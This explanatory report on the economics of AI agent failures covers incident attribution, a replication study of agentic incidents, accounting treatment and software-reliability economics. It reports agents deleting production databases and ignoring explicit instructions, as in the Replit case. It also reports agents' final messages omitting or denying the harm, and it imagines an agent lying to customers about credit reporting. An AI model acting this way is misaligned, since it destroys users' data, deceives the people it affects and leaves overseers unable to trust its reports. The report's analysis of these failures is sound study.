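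It is reasonable to blame the access controls, because the firm sets the permissions and narrower ones would have prevented the loss whatever the agent tried to do. Amazon pointed out that a person with the same access could have made the same mistake as its Kiro agent. Gizmodo accepted this but replied that, in this case, the agent made the mistake.

Settling this requires knowing how often a person and an agent each make the mistake. Suppose a person with this access deletes the wrong database once in 10,000 tasks and an agent does so once in 1,000. At $30,000 per deletion, the expected loss is $3 per task for the person and $30 for the agent. The permissions make both losses possible, but the extra $27 comes from using the agent. If a firm records only an access-control error, its records will miss that extra cost. If the agent made the mistake only as often as the person, the extra cost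 would be zero and Amazon's label would be fair.

The staff-error label fits when someone had a real chance to prevent the damage. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code to update a website when the agent deleted a live database with years of course data. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that the automation had confused live systems with duplicates because of a setup mistake on Grigorev's new laptop. Grigorev wrote that he had relied on the agent too much and had removed safety checks by letting it both plan and carry out the changes. Calling this staff error keeps a person responsible for the result, which matters because an agent can't be held responsible the way an employee can.

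Blaming the individual becomes less fair if most people would make the same mistake. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they stopped reviewing code altogether. If that habit is predictable, the resulting failures are a cost of using the agent, even if each one looks like one person's mistake.

Naming the agent as the cause makes most sense when it broke a clear instruction, as in the Replit case. It also gives the firm a record it can use to compare agents or complain to the developer. But the firm may then replace the agent and leave the permissions unchanged, so the next agent can delete the same database.

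### Testing the blamed cause

*ROGUE-AI*, a research project at Texas A&M University, tested whether the causes named in incident reports could produce the reported harm. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and compared them with the most detailed sources available. They corrected 76 records, usually by changing a number, a date or a model's name. Two others conflicted with their sources. One involved a headline blaming an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

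Wang and colleagues kept 199 incidents that they had verified, that resulted from an agent's choice and that they could reproduce without training a model. Of these, 72 had caused real harm outside a demonstration or test, and 62 of the 72 involved no attacker. Most often, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database (23 incidents), or took a major step without a confirmation or limit that a human process would require (21). The agent had mainly disregarded an explicit instruction in only seven incidents, or about 10 percent, compared with around 40 percent in the session logs and issue trackers. The difference is partly because Wang and colleagues gave each incident only one cause.

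They then built 108 offline replications of 96 incidents. Most had a matched control that lacked only the hazard blamed in the incident report. In the Replit replication, the hazard is a set of software tests that erase records in a database shared with the live site. In the control, the same tests use a temporary database. Across all replications, five current AI models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 percent of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1 percent without it. The 48 replications that involved no attacker had similar rates of 20 to 31 percent.

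This is strong evidence for removing hazards, but it doesn't clear the agents of blame. The researchers designed the controls so that even a reckless agent could not cause the harm, so they could expect a rate near zero. With the hazard present, the models still avoided harm in at least two-thirds of sessions, so the damage required both a dangerous setup and a bad choice by the agent.

Differences in setup between replications accounted for 75 percent of the variance in harm rates, and differences between the five models for only 2 percent. A deployer choosing among these models would therefore usually gain more from fixing its own systems than from its choice of model. Better models can still help. On 63 of the replications, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12 percent of sessions, compared with 15 to 35 percent for the other five.

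To find out why individual sessions went wrong, the researchers returned to 208 that had ended in harm. They changed one thing in what the model had seen before the harmful step and let it choose again. They counted a change as removing a cause if it cut the rate of harm at least in half and a neutral note did not. The results resemble the three labels:

- In 63 sessions, removing the task's request for the harmful step, or the pressure in the task, was enough. This is closest to a staff error.
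- In 53 sessions, a warning about the hazard was enough, whether it came early or late. Here the agent had not known about a danger in the firm's systems.
- In 42 sessions, the model kept taking the harmful step and no change was enough, including a warning just before the step. This is the clearest case of agent failure.

At least one change worked in 118 sessions, and more than one worked in 62 of those. So in over half the sessions with a known cause, an incident form that allowed only one cause would omit at least one change that could have prevented the harm.

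An agent's own account of an incident is unreliable. The model's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. Replit's agent admitted deleting the database and wrote that it had panicked, but its explanation is weak evidence about why the deletion happened.

In the replications, none of the five models caused harm in any of 135 sessions when a simulated user had to approve actions and allowed only those the task called for. Real approvals take people's time, though, and a tired employee may approve a harmful action. Under this rule, one model completed a smaller share of its tasks and the other four completed a larger share, but these comparisons pool different tasks.

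No model repeated the deletion in the cloud replication of the Kiro incident, but this result supports neither Amazon nor the Financial Times. Public accounts contain little detail about the conversation and computer output that came before the deletion, so the researchers had to guess that context.

A firm also can't use the harm rates to estimate how often its agents will cause damage, because the researchers built each test around a known hazard. An agent may complete thousands of ordinary tasks without encountering one. When the researchers ran ten of the replications in two commercial coding products, each product caused harm in only one of the ten.

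### Why these cases don't give an average cost

None of the accounts of the Amazon, PocketOS and Replit incidents gives a total in money. Grigorev writes in the title of his own article that he now pays 10 percent more for AWS, but the percentage is of little use without the size of the bill. Even a stated loss can be uncertain. Wang and colleagues cite a case in which an AI agent accidentally sent cryptocurrency to a stranger. One news headline valued the transfer at $250,000 and another at $442,000.

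Firms can state the bill for the model more easily than the cost of the damage. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI coding project before anyone noticed, almost five months later.

Public incident databases do not fill this gap. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents and uses AI to summarize them. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* still lists "significant data loss", without giving an amount or mentioning the recovery. *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool*, the monitor's entry on Kiro, treats the outage as a malfunction of the AI system, a description Amazon rejects. Anyone using these entries to estimate the cost of agent failures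 would overstate the PocketOS loss and accept a disputed cause for the AWS outage.

Firms rarely publicize near misses. David Loker, an executive at the code review company CodeRabbit, told Nolan about AI-written code that looked valid but would have crashed the company's database if released. A review that catches such a mistake may cost a few dollars, and most firms have no reason to publicize it. Without records of these cases or a count of the tasks that went well, no one can calculate how often serious failures happen.

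Large and embarrassing failures, by contrast, attract attention. Crane's post about PocketOS had more than 6.8 million views. This attention can distort estimates of the average cost. Suppose agents cause 1,000 failures, of which 990 cost $100 each and 10 cost $100,000 each, and the press reports five of the expensive failures and one of the cheap ones. The average cost is $83,350 across the reported failures, but $1,099 across all of them.

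| | All failures | Published failures |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000 | 6 |
| Total cost | $1,099,000 | $500,100 |
| Average cost | $1,099 | $83,350 |

The published average is about 76 times too high, so multiplying it by the firm's own number of failures would greatly overstate the firm's losses. The published total is less than half the true total, so treating it as the whole cost would understate them.

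Counting incidents over time has a similar problem. In Wang and colleagues' catalog, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more dangerous, but people also used them more and journalists covered them more. Legal reporting duties could make the count more complete, but to calculate an average cost, firms would also have to estimate the cost of each incident and count the failures too small to report.

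## Where do these costs appear in a firm's books?

A firm's accounts include most of what it spends on AI agent failures, but it is hard to work out the average cost of a failure from them. Accountants sort spending by what the firm bought and which department paid, and they rarely record what made the spending necessary.

### Following the money

When the dental equipment company's agent changed the addresses of three customers who had not moved, the costs would have reached the accounts in pieces:

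| Cost | Where it goes | What the entry looks like |
|---|---|---|
| License and model usage | Software or cloud spending | A bill for the agent |
| Checking, tracing and repairing the records | Payroll in several departments | Ordinary salaries |
| Refunds and credits to angry customers | Customer service, or a deduction from sales | One credit among many |
| Orders lost to an outage or a bad experience | Nowhere | Lower revenue |
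| Narrower permissions, better logs | IT, security or compliance budget | An engineer's time, a security tool |

The bill for the agent is the only cost that the books attribute to it. Lost orders don't appear in the books because accountants record transactions, and a customer who gives up on an order doesn't make one. If an outage closes an online shop for an afternoon, the accounts show weak sales for that day, and someone has to estimate what customers would otherwise have bought.

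Firms report these costs in two forms, management accounts and published financial statements. Management accounts are internal reports that help managers run the business. No outside body sets their format, so a firm could add a line for agent failures whenever it wanted. Published financial statements are for investors and lenders, and they follow common rules, mainly US or international accounting standards. They combine thousands of entries into a few large lines, such as cost of sales and administrative expenses. An investor usually can't find the bill for the agent there, let alone the staff time lost to its failures.

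### How a split budget hides the value of a check

Management accounts can mislead a firm even when every figure in them is correct. In the earlier example of an agent that writes price quotes, the average quote cost $76 with human review and $202 without it. Suppose the company judges the team that runs the agent by what it spends from a budget for the agent, review and rework. Losses from bad quotes that reach customers fall outside that budget and show up elsewhere, as thinner margins and lost orders.

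| Average cost per quote | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agent | $2 | $2 |
| Review | $15 | $0 |
| Rework | $9 | $0 |
| **Team's cost** | **$26** | **$2** |
| Escaped failures, outside the team's budget | $50 | $200 |
| **Firm's cost** | **$76** | **$202** |

If the team drops the review, its own cost falls by $24 per quote, but the firm's total cost rises by $126. At 1,000 quotes a year, the team can report a saving of $24,000 while the rest of the firm loses an extra $150,000. The team's manager may not know about that loss.

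The company could fix the problem without charging the team for every bad quote. Review costs the team $24 per quote and prevents $150 in losses, so the team would keep reviewing quotes if it had to bear more than 16 percent of the losses. Tracing one bad quote in six back to the team would be just enough, as long as the team expected to be charged for those quotes.

Split budgets can also lead to too much checking. Suppose the legal department pays for review and rework, while the team pays for the damage. If the agent improves until only 1 percent of its quotes are wrong, review still saves the team $7.50 per quote, so the team will keep asking for it. But review and rework cost the legal department $15.45 per quote, so the firm loses a net $7.95 on each quote it reviews.

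### What firms track now

FinOps is the practice of managing what a firm spends on cloud computing and, increasingly, other technology. In the FinOps Foundation's *State of FinOps 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,192 people in the field, 98 percent said they managed AI spending, up from 31 percent two years earlier. Some may only have been planning to, because the question also covered the next 12 months. Managing technology spending is the respondents' job, so the figure doesn't mean that 98 percent of all firms manage AI spending.

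Only 28 percent of survey respondents included labor costs or planned to, though labor accounts for most of the cost of review and rework. The press release announcing the results, the Linux Foundation's *State of FinOps Survey* (2026), nevertheless lists labor among the "normalized" parts of the job. Even a team that tracks labor may know only the total cost of its staff, not how much of their time went to repairs.

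The tool respondents requested most was finer monitoring of AI spending, by requests, processor use and tokens (the small units of text that AI companies bill for). These measure how much AI a firm uses, but not whether the work was right. Respondents also had trouble assigning AI costs to business units, so a department may not see the full bill for its own agent.

Prevention is hard to credit in any of these records. One respondent, speaking about technology spending in general, asked how programmers could get credit for avoiding waste, since "once you fix it, it's gone". The same is true of an engineer who narrows an agent's permissions. The accounts show the engineer's hours but not the database deletion that the work prevented.

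A survey by the research firm IDC found less control over AI costs than the 98 percent might suggest. *The Hidden AI Tax* (2025), a press release from the survey's sponsor, DataRobot, reports that 71 percent of respondents had little or no control over where their AI costs came from. Among organizations implementing agents, 92 percent said costs were higher than expected. IDC questioned 318 senior decision makers at organizations with more than 1,000 employees in the United States, Britain and Ireland in July 2025, when many firms were new to agents. DataRobot sells software for managing agents, so it benefits if firms think their costs are out of control.

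In the quote example, both surveys would mostly cover the $2. The IDC survey touches on failures by listing "hallucination remediation" (correcting false AI output) among the top unexpected costs of deploying agents, but DataRobot doesn't say how much the organizations spent on it.

Some newer tools report AI spending together with output. Bhati describes a GitHub dashboard that shows a firm's AI spending per programmer, alongside the number of pull requests each month. A manager could use it to calculate the AI cost of a pull request, but would need other records to find out whether a colleague spent two hours repairing it.

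### Software costs in the published accounts

When a firm builds software for its own use, US rules treat some of the cost as an asset. The firm spreads that cost over the years it expects to use the software, instead of deducting it all from this year's profit. KPMG's *FASB issues ASU Accounting for internal-use software costs* (2025) explains a recent change to these rules by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). A firm will start counting development costs as an asset once management has committed the money and the project is likely to succeed, and will stop when the software is ready to use. Training, data conversion and maintenance remain ordinary expenses. The change applies to annual periods beginning after December 15, 2027 (Prince and Orrell, *FASB Revises Internal-Use Software Cost Guidance*, 2025).

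A firm can therefore record the same repair differently depending on when it happens. Say an agent writes faulty code for a new ordering system, and programmers spend 100 hours fixing it at $60 an hour. If they fix it after launch, the work is maintenance, and the firm deducts $6,000 from that year's profit. If they fix it during development, the firm may add their pay to the software's value on its balance sheet, then deduct $2,000 a year for three years.

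The international standard for such assets, IAS 38, also separates development from maintenance. It requires firms to leave "identified inefficiencies" out of an asset's cost, and these could include some of this rework. But firms can only leave out inefficiencies they have identified, and few record how many hours their programmers spend correcting an agent.

### Losses that may or may not come

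Suppose an agent's mistake leads a customer to sue for $1 million, and the firm will either pay the full amount or nothing. An economist would value a 30 percent chance of losing at $300,000. Under US accounting rules, however, a firm books a loss only if it is probable and the firm can reasonably estimate the amount, according to KPMG's *Contingencies, commitments and guarantees* (2025). The firm then books what it expects to pay, without multiplying by the probability. The international rule, set out in the IFRS Foundation's *IAS 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets* (2026), defines "probable" as more likely than not. US rules define it as "likely to occur", which accountants usually read as a higher bar. Deloitte's *Chapter 2 — Loss Contingencies and Commitments* notes that the US definition gives no percentage, so firms have to use judgment.

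| Chance of losing the $1 million case | Expected loss | US accounts | International accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $300,000 | $0, with a note | $0, with a note |
| 60% | $600,000 | $0 or $1 million, depending on judgment | $1 million |
| 90% | $900,000 | $1 million | $1 million |

The firm uses the note to tell investors about the possible loss. If the likely payment is between $200,000 and $1 million, and no amount in that range is a better estimate than the others, a US firm books the lowest amount, $200,000. A firm using international rules would book the midpoint, $600,000, if every amount were equally likely.

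These rules apply only to events that have already happened. The company with the quoting agent can predict that about 50 bad quotes will get past its reviewers next year and cost it about $50,000. It can't book that loss today under either set of rules, because it doesn't owe anyone anything yet. The IFRS Foundation says that firms may not make provisions for future operating losses. The prediction belongs in a budget, where a manager can use it to decide whether more checking is worthwhile.

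Accruing a loss doesn't set money aside or protect the firm against the loss, according to the US accounting standard quoted by Deloitte. A firm that wants money for repairs has to keep cash available or buy insurance.

### When a seller promises to fix the problem

When a company sells equipment with a warranty against defects, it records the expected repair cost at the time of sale, before any customer complains, because it already has an obligation and can estimate the cost from past claims. KPMG distinguishes this kind of warranty, which assures the buyer that the product works as agreed, from one that provides an additional service. For a service-type warranty, the seller follows the revenue rules and records income as it provides the service.

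A software company that promised to compensate customers for its agent's mistakes might have to book the claims it expects before customers make them. If it expected claims from 5 percent of 1,000 customers, at $400 each, it would book about $20,000, though the treatment would depend on the contract. A firm that uses an agent and fixes its mistakes itself has made no such promise to an outsider, so it records the repair costs only as employees do the work.

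### Has any company reported agent failures separately?

No company appears to have published a separate figure for the cost of agent failures, though accounting rules would allow one in some cases. KPMG says that firms present a loss of this kind separately when it is unusual or infrequent. Companies have itemized software failures that did not involve agents. After its faulty security update crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024, CrowdStrike listed the related costs separately in its later earnings reports.

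A large lawsuit over a deleted database might qualify for the same treatment, but everyday corrections would not, because they are neither unusual nor infrequent. These corrections make up most of the failures in the session logs. Published accounts are therefore likely to show the rare disaster but not the half hour a day that a programmer spends correcting an agent.

Companies also describe their risks in the annual report, called a 10-K, that every US public company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and false or incomplete filings can lead to fines or lawsuits (*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, 2025). *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the SEC filings of the companies involved. Even with risks sorted into only seven broad types, 42 percent of the incidents involved a type that none of the companies involved had disclosed, either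 before or after the incident. If any mention of harm from AI had counted as a match, the share would still have been 26 percent.

These incidents involve all kinds of AI, and companies don't have to mention each one. The comparison is also about descriptions of risk, which can be complete without including any costs. Still, an investor would learn little from most of these filings about what agents' mistakes cost a company.

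### How could a firm record the rest?

The simplest method is to add a code for AI corrections to employees' timesheets. The firm would also need a code for correcting people's mistakes, for comparison. If 200 employees each spent two minutes a day recording this time, at $60 an hour, the recording would cost $88,000 over 220 working days. Recording for only one week in each quarter would cut that to $8,000 and give a rough estimate, although it might miss a rare and expensive repair.

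Timesheets work only if people know what they are correcting. The clerk in the Harbor Dental case, who blamed a typing error, would have chosen the wrong code. A database administrator could avoid this problem by comparing the agent's log with later changes and listing every record that a person edited within 90 days after the agent did. Some of those edits would be routine updates, so someone would have to check a sample. For software, Bhati recommends the more ambitious approach of recording model, testing, review and rework costs for each task or pull request, but acknowledges that not every organization can assign every cost this precisely.

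Google has long measured a related kind of work in the teams that keep its services running. Its 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* calls this work "toil" and defines it as manual, repetitive tasks that a machine could do, that bring no lasting improvement and that grow with the service. Google surveys the engineers on these teams every quarter on how much time they spend on toil. The average was about a third of their time when the book came out, and the company's limit is half. When a team has too much operational work, Google can send the excess back to the programmers who built the service, which gives them a reason to make it more reliable.

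A firm could do the same with agents by sending repairs above some limit back to the department that uses the agent. It would need a broader definition of toil than Google's, which generally excludes work that requires human judgment, because checking whether a quote is right often requires such judgment.

A quality-cost report would bring these records together by listing the costs of prevention, checking, internal failures and external failures side by side, whichever department paid them. For 1,000 reviewed quotes, the report would show $15,000 for checking, $9,000 for internal failures and $50,000 for external failures. If the team dropped the review, a manager would see the first two amounts fall to zero and the third rise to $200,000.

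Schiffauerova and Thomson found that most quality programs do without quality-cost reports, even for ordinary products. In a 2007 survey by Victor Sower and colleagues, the most common reason for not using them was a lack of management support. The survey also found no significant link between having a quality-cost system and growth in sales or profit. That may be because a report only shows a manager where the money is going, and someone still has to change the agent's permissions or pay for the review.

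## What does the economics of software reliability say about such costs?

Economists and engineers were trying to estimate the cost of unreliable software long before firms used AI agents. Their totals for the whole economy are fragile, but their models of how sellers and managers respond to defects are more useful. None of this work is about agents.

### Totals for the whole economy

The best-known early figure for the cost of software bugs in the US is $59.5 billion a year, or about 0.6 percent of the country's output at the time. It comes from *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002), which the research institute RTI prepared for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The figure covers what bugs cost the firms that use software, plus what software companies lose by finding bugs later than they could have.

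RTI surveyed two industries, financial services and the makers of cars and aircraft. It worked out an average cost per person and applied it to most of the economy:

| Group | Number of people | Cost per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software testers | 302,450 | $69,945 | $21.16 billion |
| Employees in manufacturing | 25.0 million | $459 | $11.46 billion |
| Employees in services | 74.1 million | $362 | $26.86 billion |
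| All | | | $59.48 billion |

The two industries made up only 5 percent of the economy. Almost half of the total comes from applying the costs of 98 respondents, mostly banks and credit unions, to everyone in services, including shop workers. Some of the survey's figures are also hard to reconcile. Respondents spent about 130 hours installing and testing a new system, which the study prices at $393,500, or about $3,000 an hour, although elsewhere it values staff time at $75 an hour. This discrepancy matters because installation accounts for 29 percent of the banks' estimated costs.

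NIST describes the national figures as approximations. They leave out government, households and software whose failure could kill someone.

The Consortium for Information & Software Quality (CISQ), an industry group, later published much larger totals. CISQ's *The Cost of Poor Software Quality in the US* (2020) arrived at $2.08 trillion:

| Part | How CISQ estimated it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuccessful projects | $1.6 trillion of IT spending, of which 25 percent goes to new projects and 65 percent of that to troubled ones | $260 billion |
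| Old systems | Midpoint between $240 billion and $800 billion, then halved to avoid double counting | $260 billion |
| Failures in use | Growth since an earlier estimate of $1.275 trillion | $1.56 trillion |

Failures in use make up three-quarters of the total. Their estimated cost matches the 2018 estimate plus 22.5 percent, which is three years of growth at 7 percent, although only two years had passed. Another calculation in the same report, based on failures in the news, puts the US share at $686 billion, which would reduce the total to about $1.2 trillion.

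Two years later, CISQ's *The Cost of Poor Software Quality in the US* (2022) raised the total to at least $2.41 trillion, partly by adding 15 percent inflation to the cost of failures. It estimated US cybercrime losses at $1.44 trillion by assuming that the US share of global losses equals its share of the world economy. The 2020 edition had used the US share of the IT market instead and got $1.92 trillion, while noting that other US studies had found $100 billion to $200 billion. The 2022 report's sponsors, Synopsys and Undo, sell tools for finding software faults.

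CISQ's latest total is about 40 times NIST's, but CISQ also counts canceled projects, old systems and cybercrime, so the difference doesn't measure how software quality changed. A firm can't use either total to work out what its own agents' failures cost.

In NIST's survey, RTI asked financial firms how much they would save if their software had fewer bugs. The firms expected that removing half of the bugs would cut the cost of major failures by 32 percent and installation costs, which include testing new software, by 31 percent. Removing three-quarters of the bugs would cut the cost of major failures by 46 percent, but installation costs by only 35 percent. Customers keep testing as long as they expect some bugs. The same probably applies to agents, since a reviewer who reads every quote costs $15 per quote whether the agent gets 20 percent of them wrong or 5 percent.

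### Multiplying the visible cost

A firm that can't measure its hidden costs may be tempted to estimate them as a multiple of its visible ones. In the 1920s and 1930s, Herbert Heinrich of the insurance company Travelers made the best-known claim of this kind, that the indirect costs of workplace accidents, such as lost working time and damaged materials, were four times the direct costs of compensation and medical care.

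Critics object that nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because his original records are not available, and that it varies too much between accidents to serve as a rule. A cost calculator from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, for example, uses a ratio of 4.5 for the cheapest injuries and 1.1 for the most expensive. For software, CISQ has put hidden costs at 6 to 50 times the visible ones. A firm with $10,000 in visible costs would therefore have to budget between $60,000 and $500,000 for hidden ones.

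Heinrich's basic point holds for agents, because invoices and refunds show only part of what failures cost. But the ratio of the other costs to the bill for the agent isn't fixed. In the example of the agent that writes price quotes, it is 37 if someone reviews the quotes and 100 if nobody does. If the developer halved its price, both ratios would double, even though the failures would cost the same.

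### How agents differ from ordinary software

An ordinary program usually does the same thing each time it gets the same input, so a programmer who can reproduce a bug can fix it and confirm that it is gone. But an agent may handle the same request correctly nine times and fail on the tenth. An agent that fails 2 percent of the time still has a 67 percent chance of passing 20 tests in a row. A deployer therefore needs many tests to find out how often a fault occurs, and can rarely rule it out completely.

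An agent's behavior can also change without any action by the deployer, because the developer updates the model. An updated agent might write better quotes but ignore a discount limit that it used to follow. The dental equipment company needed about 140 correct quotes in a row to be confident that it could stop reviewing them. After an update, it would have to start again, at a cost of $2,100 in review time. Vendors of online software also change their products, but they can usually list which parts of the code they changed, whereas retraining a model can alter its behavior on tasks that the developer didn't mean to change.

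Many firms use the same model and so share its flaws, as also happens with ordinary software. According to CISQ, a medium-sized application contains 200 to 300 components from outside suppliers. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) found in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* that how quickly a vendor fixes a shared flaw depends on which other companies have it, even if they are not competitors.

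A shared flaw may be harder to recognize in a model than in conventional software, because it can be a general tendency instead of a faulty line of code. A model that tends to change every record matching a name could misdirect invoices at one firm and delete files at another. Each firm may treat its own case as an isolated accident, so the developer may never learn that the cases have the same cause.

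### Release now, patch later

A company that finds a fault in 100,000 washing machines it has sold must repair each one. At $50 per machine, that costs $5 million. A software company can write one patch and copy it to every customer for almost nothing. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models this difference. Because the cost of writing a patch doesn't depend on the number of customers, a software company has a reason to release a product early, with more bugs, and fix it once the market has grown.

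Suppose fixing a fault before launch would delay it by a month and cost the seller $500,000 in lost profit. A washing machine company should wait, because repairs after launch would cost ten times as much. If a software company can patch the fault after launch for $100,000, it will make more money by launching immediately, unless complaints and refunds cost it more than $400,000.

Early release can also benefit customers, who get to use the product sooner. In the model, a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, probably because it doesn't collect all of the benefit that customers would get from an earlier launch. It still releases a product with more bugs than a comparable seller of physical goods would, and it spends more on fixing them afterward. The 2003 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* also covers competition between two companies.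 The one with the more valuable product launches earlier than a monopolist would, and its product has more bugs at first but gets better support.

A vendor that runs its software on its own computers, as many AI developers do with their models, bears more of the cost of defects than one whose customers run the software themselves. In the model in *Patching the Cloud* (2015), such a vendor still makes the most profit by releasing earlier, with more defects, and fixing a smaller share of them.

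These results are theoretical, and the size of the effect depends on the costs involved. The basic incentive applies well to AI developers, who can update a model once for all their customers. But fixing a model later is less dependable than patching ordinary software, because more training may make a failure rarer without eliminating it, and may cause new ones.

An update also can't undo what an agent has already done. Suppose the developer corrects the flaw that made the agent change all four Harbor Dental records. The agent will handle the next request properly, but the three wrong addresses will stay wrong until someone at the dental equipment company finds and corrects them.

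### How firefighting crowds out prevention

Deployers also have to choose between getting work done now and preventing failures later. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) explain how firms can get stuck making the wrong choice. They draw on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals and telecommunications, and on simulations of how the problem develops.

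In their model, output depends on the hours people work and on their capability, meaning the usable work they produce per hour. Capability declines if nobody maintains it. When output falls below the target, managers can push people to work harder, which helps right away. They can also have people improve the process, but this takes months for simple machinery and can take years for product development.

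Managers under pressure tend to ask people to work harder. Once people can't work any more hours, they skip maintenance and improvement to free up time. Output rises at first, because capability takes a while to decline. Later, defects and breakdowns take up more of the day, output falls below the target again, and managers ask for even more work. The same loop can help a firm, because a better process leaves people more time to improve it further.

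A hypothetical office team has 160 working hours a week. It spends 100 producing finished work with its AI agents, 40 repairing the agents' mistakes and 20 on prevention, such as testing the agents after model updates. This much prevention keeps the repair time steady. Weekly repair time would rise by five hours each month if the team stopped all prevention, and fall by five hours each month if it doubled prevention.

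| Month | Weekly hours of finished work with no prevention | With 20 hours of prevention | With 40 hours of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| 3 | 110 | 100 | 90 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 7 | 90 | 100 | 110 |

A manager who stops prevention gets better results for four months and might conclude that prevention was a waste of time. By the seventh month, the team has fallen behind. Restoring 20 hours of prevention would now reduce finished work from 90 hours to 70, so the manager will find it harder than at the start.

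Rewards often make the problem worse. The Systems Thinker's *Superstitious Learning* points out that companies reward people for fixing crises rather than preventing them. An administrator who works late into the night to restore a deleted database will get more thanks than one who kept it from being deleted, because people don't notice a deletion that never happened.

Something similar may have happened at the software company that ordered its programmers to double their output. As the volume of changes grew, people there reviewed a smaller share of them, which resembles the shortcuts in the model. The company's records don't show whether its capability declined as a result. Repenning and Sterman say they saw the same pattern in almost every organization they studied, but case studies can't establish how common it is among firms in general.

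Firms that use agents also have advantages that the factories in these studies lacked. Agents can do some of the testing and repair, so the team may be able to restore prevention without giving up as much finished work. The developer may also release a better model, which would raise the team's capability without any effort from the team and could rescue a firm that has neglected prevention. But expecting a better model soon gives managers even less reason to fix their own systems, and the new model may not solve their particular problems.

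### How much protection is worth buying?

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, ask how much a firm should spend to protect its information from attackers. In their model, v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm buys no extra protection. L is the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one. If the firm spends z dollars, the probability of success falls to S(z, v). The firm chooses z to maximize:

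[v − S(z, v)]L − z

The net benefit of security spending is the expected loss it prevents minus the spending itself. A firm should keep spending until one more dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assume that each additional dollar reduces the risk of a breach by less than the one before. For two broad classes of functions relating spending to that risk, they find that the best amount to spend is never more than about 37 percent of the loss expected without the spending, and is usually well below that.

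The 37 percent is easiest to derive when a fixed amount of spending always halves the remaining risk. The risk is then S = ve^(−kz), where a higher k means more effective protection. If x = kvL, the best spending as a share of the expected loss is ln(x)/x, or zero if x is below 1. This share peaks at x = e, where it equals 1/e, or about 37 percent.

The same calculation can be applied to agents by replacing the attack with a failure. Without review, bad quotes would cost the dental equipment company $200,000 for every 1,000 quotes. How much it should spend on prevention depends on how well prevention works:

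| Cost of halving the remaining loss | Best spending | Share of the expected loss | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $37,900 | 19% | $14,400 |
| $50,000 | $73,600 | 37% | $72,100 |
| $100,000 | $47,100 | 24% | $144,300 |
| $150,000 | $0 | 0% | $200,000 |

The company can remove most of the loss if prevention is cheap, but if prevention is very expensive, it does better to accept the loss or stop using the agent. The formula leaves out the option of stopping.

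Security professionals still use 37 percent of the expected loss as a benchmark for spending (Active Cyber, 2026), but it is not a general limit. According to the blog post *Cost-Benefits, Incentives, and Knowing What to Do*, Jan Willemson showed that under weaker assumptions the best amount to spend can be as much as 100 percent of the expected loss.

Reviewing quotes is one case where the benchmark is wrong. If each review cost $100 instead of $15, reviewing 1,000 quotes would cost $100,000, or half of the expected loss, but the company would still come out $41,000 ahead after paying for rework. The benchmark fails because Gordon and Loeb assume diminishing returns, while the thousandth review prevents as much loss as the first.

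Their model also covers only a single period, so a firm deploying an agent would have to repeat the calculation when an update to the AI model changed the failure rate. It counts the firm's own losses but not its customers', and it excludes catastrophic losses.

The firm also needs to know its expected loss, and hidden costs can make its estimate far too low. Suppose $50,000 of prevention would halve the dental equipment company's losses, but the company records only $50,000 of the $200,000 it loses. If it applied the formula to its recorded losses, it would spend nothing on prevention, when the right amount is $73,600.

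## When do these costs push firms toward safety investment?

A firm that loses money when its AI agents misbehave has a reason to prevent the misbehavior. The agents' developer has a reason to help, because it wants to keep the firm as a customer. If both motives were strong enough, agents would become safer without new laws.

### The case for self-interest

An agent that ignores instructions or misreports its work is a defective product. In this account, even if nobody cares about safety for its own sake, firms will pay more for a better agent, and developers that can't supply one will lose sales.

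In the quote example, raising the share of correct quotes from 80 to 90 percent was worth $29,500 a year to the dental equipment company. If 1,000 companies used the same model in the same way, the improvement would be worth $29.5 million a year in total, and the developer would have to train the model only once. Training that no single customer would pay for could therefore be profitable for the developer.

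Developers also lose sales when their agents are unreliable, because firms keep them away from valuable work. In a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, 43 percent trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39 percent restricted them to supervised or less important work (Fortune, 2025). In a 2026 survey of 951 companies by the consulting firm Bain & Company, only 7 percent ran fully autonomous agents, while 38 percent required human approval. Bain warns that a company whose business case assumed full automation may not get the savings it expected. A developer whose agents needed less supervision could offer those savings and charge for them.

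### Failures that nobody notices

The usual reply is that customers only punish failures that they notice and that harm them fairly soon. Suppose the dental equipment company also has its agent chase late payments, and the agent falsely tells customers that the company has reported them to a credit agency. Customers pay faster. The company sees only the payments, so it gives the agent more accounts to chase.

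Developers have the same problem when they learn from complaints. Training that reduces complaints may produce a model that makes fewer mistakes, or one whose mistakes are harder to spot.

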